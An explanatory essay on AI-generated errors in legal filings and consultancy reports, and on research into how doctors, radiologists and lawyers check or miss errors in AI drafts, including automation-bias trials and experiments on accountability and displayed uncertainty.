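Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts his count at 2,334 on November 23, 2026. The quarterly figure fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, and the fourth quarter had 117 by that date. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

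At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end near 200, though recent decisions may take time to reach him. Courts often rule months after a filing, so part of the decline reflects briefs filed in late 2025 and early 2026.

Many of these filings come from people without a lawyer. The database listed 239 cases of hallucination by lawyers in the United States when a federal appeals court consulted it in February 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 of its 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that the split doesn't show which group makes more errors.

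### Four errors and the work of finding them

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* labels false material as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented. Adding omissions gives four types of error. The times below are rough estimates for a lawyer with a legal database open.

| Error | What the draft contains | Work needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A case, book or article that doesn't exist | Look up the reference: about a minute |
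| Misquoted source | A real source, with words that aren't in it | Open it and search for the words: two or three minutes |
| Misdescribed source | A real source that doesn't support the claim | Read the relevant part and understand it: ten minutes or more, plus legal training |
| Omission | Nothing | Search afresh, with no obvious point to stop |

An invented case is quick to expose if its citation gives a volume and page number, but the search can take much longer without them. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) recalls *Mata v. Avianca*, the first high-profile incident of this kind in the US federal courts, where the citation for one invented decision led to a different case.

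A real case with the wrong description is harder to catch. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a case passes a check in KeyCite, a tool that shows how later courts have treated a decision. A quick skim may also confirm that the case concerns a related area of law. KeyCite is more useful for finding omissions, because it could lead the employment lawyer to the missing appeal decision if that decision cites the older case.

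Claim 5 in the employment brief is an example of a misdescribed source. Claim 9 fits none of the four rows, because the lawyer can catch its wrong date only by comparing two documents in the file.

### Two briefs with real cases and false contents

*Fletcher*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided in February 2026, shows that the problem has moved well beyond invented cases. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a single reply brief. The brief attributed 15 of the quotations to court decisions and one to the opponent's brief. Three of the other misstatements attributed legal propositions to cases that don't contain them. In the remaining two, the brief said that an earlier court had reversed a sanction it had affirmed, and denied that the opponent had served a formal motion when it had.

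Some of the inventions were close to the truth. The brief quoted the Supreme Court's *Fox v. Vice* as limiting fees to those that "would not have been incurred but for the frivolous claim." The Court did hold something very like that, but in different words. A lawyer who remembered the case well could read the sentence and notice nothing odd, while a text search would immediately show that the quotation wasn't in the opinion.

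The errors went uncorrected for about three months until the court raised them, and the lawyer said she first learned of them from the court's order. Elrod concluded that the lawyer had taken no steps to verify the facts in the brief and had been evasive about using AI, and the court ordered her to pay $2,500. The case is therefore weak evidence about which way of presenting AI output works best, because a link can't help someone who doesn't open it.

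In *Leiske v. Kidd* (Will, 2026), a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22, 2026, and the defendants exposed false citations and quotations in it five days later. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. It still cited one decision, about using corporate money for personal benefit, as authority for a general principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries.

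Removing the quotation marks made the brief harder to check. A text search can expose a misquotation, but without the marks a reader has to study the cited decision to see that it doesn't support the sentence. The lawyer had initially blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review, and Will replied that counsel cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry.

Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the signer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the search tool he used. A junior attorney and a paralegal checked the citations, and he filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm, which had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Training and a designated checker evidently weren't enough here, though one case can't show how often they work.

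### The lawyer who gets the filing last

Courts often require an out-of-town lawyer to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted there who may sign or file the papers. In a 2026 ruling, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had broken rules of professional conduct after false AI-generated authorities appeared in a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local counsel said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two attorneys but did not sanction the local counsel.

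The lack of time seems to have affected the penalty without excusing the breach. Local counsel can't count on such leniency, or on the argument that somebody else wrote the brief. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), local counsel signed and filed an unchecked brief from a colleague elsewhere, and a federal judge in Pennsylvania found both lawyers in violation. The judge wrote that members of that court's bar swear to ensure that out-of-town counsel follow its rules. A Kansas judge fined four attorneys a total of $12,000 for signing papers with false citations and quotations, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

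The person who checks or signs a draft may never have seen the assistant that produced it. If the assistant shows its sources in a side panel and the drafting lawyer sends only the finished brief, local counsel has to find every passage again. Evidence included in the document, such as a table of claims with quoted passages and page numbers, would still be available to local counsel an hour before the deadline.

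### Deloitte's refund

Consultants' reports have also contained invented sources. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cited publications that didn't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that its team had used a language model.

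Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem when he saw a law professor credited with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Checking this took him almost no effort because he already knew her work. A civil servant without that knowledge would have had to look up each reference.

The corrected report kept its recommendations. They may well have been sound, but removing false references doesn't show that they were. A reader still has to judge whether the remaining evidence supports them. Another large firm had similar trouble in June 2026, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026).

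### Why the public record favours invented sources

An opponent can prove in a sentence that a case was invented, but showing that a real case doesn't support a point requires an argument about what the case means, and the judge may see only an ordinary disagreement between lawyers. The signer in *Leiske* tried to turn the dispute into such a disagreement by insisting that his authorities were real and supported his arguments.

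Suppose AI-assisted briefs contain 1,000 invented cases and 1,000 misdescribed ones, and someone exposes 40% of the invented cases but only 4% of the misdescribed ones. The public record would then contain 400 invented cases and 40 misdescribed ones. If better tools eliminated the invented cases and changed nothing else, recorded errors would fall by 91%, while actual errors would fall by half.

The percentages are made up, but they show why the falling count in Charlotin's database is weak evidence about errors as a whole. Elrod observes that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise. The database records hardly any omissions, because Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a case left out of a draft isn't hallucinated material.

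Courts sometimes miss even invented cases. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia judge who sided with a party that had apparently relied on fake citations, before an appeals court vacated the order. Other errors surface because the signer reports them. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (Choe-Groves), a patent case in Delaware, the plaintiff's lawyer told the court about AI errors in a brief he had already filed. If a lawyer found such errors and stayed quiet, they would not appear in the database unless somebody else noticed them.

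The record also can't show how often AI-drafted filings contain errors. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares more than 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, and gets a rate of about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the count includes only errors that somebody caught. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many of the 40 million cases involved AI drafting. If one in a hundred did, the rate among those cases would be about one in 400.

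Hallucinated citations are easier to count in research papers, because software can look up every reference whether or not a reader has complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. They were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording resembled AI-assisted writing, and among small and early-career teams. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

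All these papers had named authors, so many signers evidently skip even a one-minute check. The audit covers only references that don't exist. Counting misdescribed sources on the same scale would require comparing millions of claims with the papers they cite.

### Draft replies to patients

Several hospital record systems now show an AI draft reply beside a patient's message, and the clinician can edit the draft or write a new reply. No opposing counsel checks these replies for mistakes, but the software records all of them. Researchers can therefore measure how often clinicians use the drafts, how much they edit them and how long they spend, across all messages, including those that nobody complained about.

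*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of drafts. Changes to the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while clinical support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

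The time from message to reply fell by 6.76%, although clinicians took slightly more steps in the software. That time includes the hours a message can wait before anyone opens it, so the drop doesn't measure how much working time clinicians saved. The system also drafted answers to every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so clinicians had extra text to review that they would never send.

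*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a Dutch academic hospital over 16 weeks. The clinicians sent 919 messages and began 529 of them, or 58%, from the AI draft. In 302 of those 529, less than a tenth of the wording matched the draft by the researchers' main measure. The other 227 kept more of the draft. They make up a quarter of all messages sent, which is not far from the New York result.

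| How the clinician replied | Messages | Median time before starting | Median time writing | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Draft, less than 10% kept | 302 | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Draft, 10% or more kept | 227 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |

Clinicians who kept much of the draft spent longer reading first but then wrote faster. Their total time differed by four seconds from the time taken to write a reply from a blank page, which was not a statistically significant difference. Their replies were longer, at a median of 54 words against 34, so they sent more text in about the same time, though patients may not have needed the extra words. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, and they may have kept the ones that answered easy questions.

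The drafts that clinicians largely kept had a median of 53 words, which takes around 15 seconds to read. Those clinicians started about 19 seconds later than the ones who used a blank page. That left little time to look up a lab result before they started, though they could have done so while editing. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also excluded the longest reading and writing times as probable interruptions, and some of those may have been the most careful checks.

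Measures of how much text changed don't show what changed. The Dutch researchers used two standard scores that count matching words. For the 302 replies that kept little of the draft, the median was 58% on one score and 1% on the other, so the measured amount of editing depends heavily on the choice of score. Either score would barely change if a doctor corrected "10 mg" to "100 mg." In one published example, the draft told a patient with norovirus to wait until three weeks after the symptoms before sending a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks after the virus and explained what would happen if the result was high.

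Other hospitals' results are similar. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, list use rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% in live record systems. The 17.5% rate comes from Afshar and colleagues, who found that clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. In their examples, the physicians kept the draft's pleasantries and rewrote its substance. Most of this evidence concerns GPT-4, so clinicians may well use more of the drafts written by the much stronger models of late 2026.

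The largest comparison is a 2026 analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural American health system. The researchers built a tool that compares AI drafts with the replies clinicians write. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that the drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

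In one conversation, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. A doctor who checked only the draft's statement about the drug could have found it acceptable and never asked about pregnancy.

Dartmouth says physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing, but the researchers have left measuring editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if doctors need to edit less than 30% of it. A draft that differs from the clinician's own reply isn't always wrong, since two doctors can answer the same patient differently and both be right.

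### What an unedited draft means

When a log shows that a draft was sent unedited, a reader can't tell whether the clinician checked it and found it right or never read it. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 drafts, five of them wrong. Doctors at the first clinic check every draft and correct the five. Doctors at the second check none, but change the greeting in five correct drafts. Both logs show 95 unedited drafts and five edited ones, even though only the second clinic sent out the five wrong drafts.

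Low use is just as ambiguous. Clinicians who reject four drafts in five may be catching mistakes, or they may dislike the tone. More detailed logs would help somewhat. If a draft mentions a potassium result and the doctor sends it without opening the lab page, the doctor probably didn't check that result, unless it was already on the screen or fresh in memory. To find out how many errors got through, independent clinicians would have to compare a random sample of sent replies with the patients' records.

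### AI-written visit notes

Some clinics now use AI scribes, which record and transcribe the conversation between doctor and patient, then use a language model to draft a note. The doctor reviews the note and approves it. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of such tools and of older dictation software. In simulations, clinicians spent a mean of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. In one comparison, AI scribes took about a minute to produce a first draft from a fifteen-minute visit.

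Most studies in live clinics reported that doctors spent less time on notes. But many had no control group, and the time savings were more consistent in studies whose authors declared financial ties to the product. Several studies also found that notes got longer while doctors typed a smaller share of them, so doctors were signing more text that they hadn't written.

The review's most reassuring figure is that human review cuts clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This figure needs care because it comes from a 2018 study of dictation by Zhou and colleagues, before language models wrote notes. Doctors dictated into speech-recognition software, professional transcriptionists corrected the text, and the doctors then signed it. Much of the improvement may be the transcriptionists' work, and a doctor with an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist. A language model's mistakes may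 also be harder to spot because they tend to read smoothly, while speech-recognition errors can leave an obviously wrong word in a sentence.

The review's error rates for language models come from Asgari and colleagues (2025), who studied AI summaries of consultations. About 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained something the source didn't support, and the notes left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. Clinicians rated 44% of the unsupported sentences and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if uncorrected.

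The two rates have different bases, which makes omissions look rarer than they are. If a visit produces 120 sentences of conversation and a 30-sentence note, the rates imply about 0.2 major inventions and 0.7 major omissions per note. These are errors in drafts that no doctor has reviewed yet. Neither Zhou's figures nor Asgari's measure how many of a language model's errors remain after a busy doctor has signed the note.

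O'Kane and colleagues explain that omissions are particularly difficult for reviewers because they have to notice what is absent. A doctor who reads that the patient takes 50 mg of a drug can compare the number with the prescription. If the patient mentioned chest pain in passing and the scribe left it out, nothing in the note will remind the doctor, who may have seen twenty other patients by the evening. Reading the transcript would help, but fifteen minutes of talk is roughly 2,000 words and takes eight or nine minutes to read, about twice as long as the clinicians in the simulations spent editing.

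A short list of symptoms, drugs and instructions that came up in the visit but not in the note would be much quicker to check. O'Kane and colleagues list automatic flags for likely omissions as a possible future feature. If the same model writes both the note and the list, it may miss the same remark twice. Using a second scribe could make the comparison more independent, but different products agreed on only 35.8% of statements about the same encounter. Software would have to separate the few important differences from the many trivial ones before a doctor could use them.

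## Trials in which professionals received wrong advice

Researchers could use seeded errors to tell apart the two clinics whose logs looked the same, because they would know in advance where each mistake was. If each clinic had received five seeded errors, the doctors who checked would have caught all five, and those who only changed greetings would have caught none.

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the trial closest to a signer's ordinary work. They gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. epocrates adds that 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors.

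Most other trials give professionals advice about a case and score their final answer. Professionals also make mistakes without advice, so that score needs to be compared with their unaided accuracy. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time alone, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 25 points lower than with correct advice, but only 10 points lower than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

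### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

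The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive error-free recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Under the plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings they cited for and against each one, their top choice and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to.

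| Measure | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, although the second group received bad advice on only three. If their performance on the other three was unaffected and all six were equally hard, the doctors in that group named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with bad advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest couldn't be misled by advice they never opened, so the effect on those who did open it was probably larger than the average effect.

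Twenty hours of training didn't fully protect these doctors from wrong advice, but it may have helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had the training, so nobody knows how an untrained group would have done. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Qazi's group has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 trained doctors, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

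Doctors can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A training course that only made doctors more suspicious would help them catch more wrong advice, but it could also lead them to ignore more good advice.

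AI has done better in trials where it marks a spot on an image. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. Sánchez suggests that AI may do better in such trials because its output is easier to check. A radiologist can look at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Goh's trial didn't test this explanation, but the explanation fits the report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

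### Drafts that change what a doctor decides

A draft can do harm even if a reviewer would not mark any sentence in it as wrong. The best-known evidence is *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), an early study with GPT-4 at a Boston hospital in 2023. Six radiation oncologists answered messages from fictional cancer patients, first from scratch and then by editing GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 messages in both stages.

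The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in or explaining a symptom. The edited drafts were not detectably different from the unedited ones in their mix of content, but very different from what the doctors had written alone. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts offered more education, self-care advice and contingency plans, and were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to mention any step the doctor would take.

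Chen and colleagues suspect *anchoring*, in which a person starts from the first answer they see and adjusts it too little. Suppose a cancer patient writes about new back pain. A doctor replying from scratch might write "come in today," because the pain could mean that a tumour is pressing on the spine. The AI draft gives sensible advice about rest and painkillers and tells the patient to call if the pain gets worse. The doctor finds nothing wrong in it and approves it, so the patient stays at home. A catch rate that counts only false statements would not include this error.

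The doctors also agreed with each other more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement about content rose from 0.10 to 0.52. That consistency benefits patients if the draft is right, but if the draft underestimates the urgency, several doctors may make the same mistake, and a second opinion from a colleague who saw the same draft is less useful.

Urgency was the drafts' main weakness. In 11 of 156 assessments, the oncologists judged that the draft risked severe harm if sent unedited, and in one more, death. Most of these drafts misjudged how serious the situation was or what the patient should do about it. Of all drafts, 58% were safe and usable without edits, according to Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*.

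The study is weaker evidence about the doctors' judgment than about the text they produced. The researchers asked them only to make each draft acceptable, so they had little reason to delete harmless advice that they would not have written themselves. By contrast, the physicians in Tai-Seale's live study rewrote the substance of the drafts.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a more direct test, in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong among physicians who saw the model's explanation first. A doctor could guard against this by taking a few seconds, before opening the draft, to decide how soon the patient needs to be seen.

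### How much experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, but the study, which predates current assistants, didn't use a working one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

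*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 fictional patients, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The researchers prepared a right and a wrong estimate for every case, and each resident saw only one before recommending a next step, such as a biopsy or annual screening.

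In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms, and the figures below for this study give the share of readings that rated cases with false alarms as unremarkable. This study compares readings with AI to readings without it, while the other two studies compare wrong advice with right advice.

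| Study | Readers | Comparison | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct BI-RADS category | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct recommendation | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Aneurysm study: rated unremarkable | Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
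| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in all three studies, but by very different amounts. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography study still lost 37 points, while the most experienced readers in the other two lost almost nothing.

Part of the reason may be that the errors were obvious. The wrong risk estimates in the 2026 study differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, which someone who knew the subject could hardly miss. When the estimate was wrong, median confidence in it fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale among advanced residents, but only from 4 to 3 among early-stage residents. Their recommendations suffered most in malignant cases, where the stakes were highest and the share they got right fell from 92% to 48%.

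All the advanced residents had also completed a breast imaging rotation, so their advantage may come from knowing the subject rather than from years on the job. A senior employment lawyer signing a brief that raises a tax question might be more like the early-stage residents.

The 2026 study has other limits. About half of the estimates were wrong, and the cases were text without images. The patients were fictional and had no biopsy results, so the correct answers came from two radiologists' agreement. Even with good advice, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS group only 57.3% of the time. No resident worked without an estimate.

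Experienced readers can also miss cancers that the software fails to mark. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. The study was small and its cases contained unusually many AI errors, but of these experiments it is the most similar to the example of the employment lawyer's missing appeal decision. Readers used to seeing problems marked may search less carefully where there is no mark.

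Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general willingness to follow advice when the answer is uncertain.

### A diagnostic copilot that made its own mistakes

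Mistakes that researchers invent may be easier or harder to notice than the ones AI systems make. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) avoided this problem in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* by studying errors the software made itself. Thirteen family doctors in the Madrid region held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctor.

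The study hid the suggestion in some consultations, which shows how often doctors make the same error without seeing it. When a wrong suggestion was displayed, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who couldn't see the wrong suggestion still made the matching error in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), because the same cases had misled them too. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 36.8), which is compatible with anything from no overreliance to a great deal of it.

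Overall, the doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, against 62.3% without it, after adjustment. Consultations with the assistant lasted about 35 seconds longer. The gains came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter, the doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant, though that was an exploratory result.

The comparison favours the assistant somewhat, because the doctors without it couldn't look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool. Still, a trial that measured only how often doctors followed wrong suggestions would have missed the overall benefit and the errors they would have made anyway.

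### Beyond medicine, and beyond the laboratory

Nearly all of this evidence comes from doctors. Trials in which practising lawyers, auditors or code reviewers check AI drafts containing planted errors are hard to find, although the design would suit their work well. For example, a researcher could change one date in a brief or one balance in an audit file and record who noticed.

The medical results probably transfer better to some parts of a lawyer's work than to others. A doctor reading a fictional case often has no document that settles the diagnosis. A lawyer judging how strong an argument is, or whether a decision is missing from the draft, is in much the same position. But to check a date, the employment lawyer can open the dismissal letter and see that it is March 4. Lawyers who check the document could catch far more than one third of errors like that.

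Errors were also far more common in these trials than they would be in a useful product. For participants who received wrong advice, between 30% and half of all the advice they received was wrong, so the trials exaggerate the overall damage. But frequent errors may also put people on guard, so the chance of catching any one error could be lower in practice, as it was for radiologists looking for rare cancers.

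The fictional cases could also bias the results in either direction. A doctor in a trial can't examine the patient, phone them or ask a colleague, but also has no patients waiting and knows that researchers will mark the answers. It is harder to say whether people take less care when no patient can be hurt and no licence is at stake. This matters a great deal for signers, because their role assumes that responsibility makes people check.

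### Whether responsibility improves checking

In a press release from RSNA, a radiologists' society, Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. Most of the experimental evidence on this is much older and comes from aviation.

In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in a simulated cockpit where the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance than others had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also emphasised perceived accountability in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*.

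The link between felt accountability and checking came from an analysis after the experiment, so it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more. The failure of imposed accountability is probably more relevant to signers. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, and an experimenter's instruction adds little to that. Lawyers are likewise already accountable under Rule 11 without another warning, and court records include many who didn't check.

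*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a later thesis, Wilkins counts the experiment among those where accountability improved performance, but finds surprisingly little research on accountability between people and automation.

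How much people check should depend on what they have to answer for. In the cost model, answering for accuracy raises *L*, the signer's loss from an error that gets through, so more checks become worthwhile. Answering for speed raises *c*, because each minute of checking now counts against the signer. Answering for overall performance involves both accuracy and speed, so its effect depends on which one people think their supervisor cares about. A clinic that holds doctors responsible for errors but measures them on replies per hour may get less checking than one would expect from its rules.

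A recent trial could provide evidence on current AI, but the registry lists no results. ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an online experiment with 96 hospital doctors in China, which ended in January 2026. Researchers told one group that they alone were responsible for the diagnosis, and another that they shared responsibility equally with the AI. A third group saw reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and a fourth received no message about responsibility.

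The reminders appear only when a doctor disagrees with a suggestion, so a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion never sees them. They also combine responsibility with a prompt to think again, so any benefit would be hard to attribute to responsibility alone.

Another approach is to hold professionals accountable for checking. Sánchez supports the ethicist Sokol's proposal that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, giving reasons other than that the system produced it. For claim 9, the lawyer would have to write down which document confirms the dismissal date, and a blank entry would show that nobody had checked. These notes take time to write, so they are most practical where the assistant has already put the evidence beside the claim.

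## Experiments on how uncertainty is shown

A lawyer who has to record which document confirms each claim still has to decide which claims to check first. An assistant could help by marking the claims most likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, from cautious wording to coloured highlights, mostly on members of the public answering trivia or medical questions. The main exception is a trial in which Qazi's group tested doctors on diagnosis.

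The simplest hedge is a notice that the AI can make mistakes. It applies equally to all twelve claims in the employment brief, so a lawyer with time to check only two might as well pick them at random. The same is true if the assistant begins every sentence with "it appears that" or states an average accuracy of 95%.

### What readers miss in a fluent answer

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. These probabilities contain some information about which answers are doubtful, so researchers can use them as a rough measure of the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this measure with readers' confidence in the answers. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the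 chance that each answer was right.

People and models can be compared by how often they give a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, when both answers are picked at random. Guessing would do this half the time. The models' own probabilities did it about 75% to 78% of the time, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations did it only 59% or 60% of the time. The explanations therefore didn't convey to readers most of what the probabilities could reveal.

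Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure." Confidence rose with each increase in length. Across all three models, people ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest responses, which is no real difference. A paragraph of reasoning under claim 5 could therefore make a lawyer more willing to accept the citation without making the error any easier to see.

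Steyvers and colleagues also simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence. They had shown participants low-, medium- and high-confidence versions of the answers, and they kept only the responses where the version fit the model's probability. In this subset, participants' estimates followed the models' real accuracy more closely, but participants were no more accurate when they had to answer multiple-choice questions themselves.

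The participants mostly didn't know enough to do better than the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. The hedge could show them that an answer was doubtful, but not which answer was right. A lawyer can check a doubtful answer by opening the cited decision, so a good hedge should be more useful to a lawyer than it was to the participants.

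### Cautious wording

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 American crowd workers answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of the AI answers were wrong.

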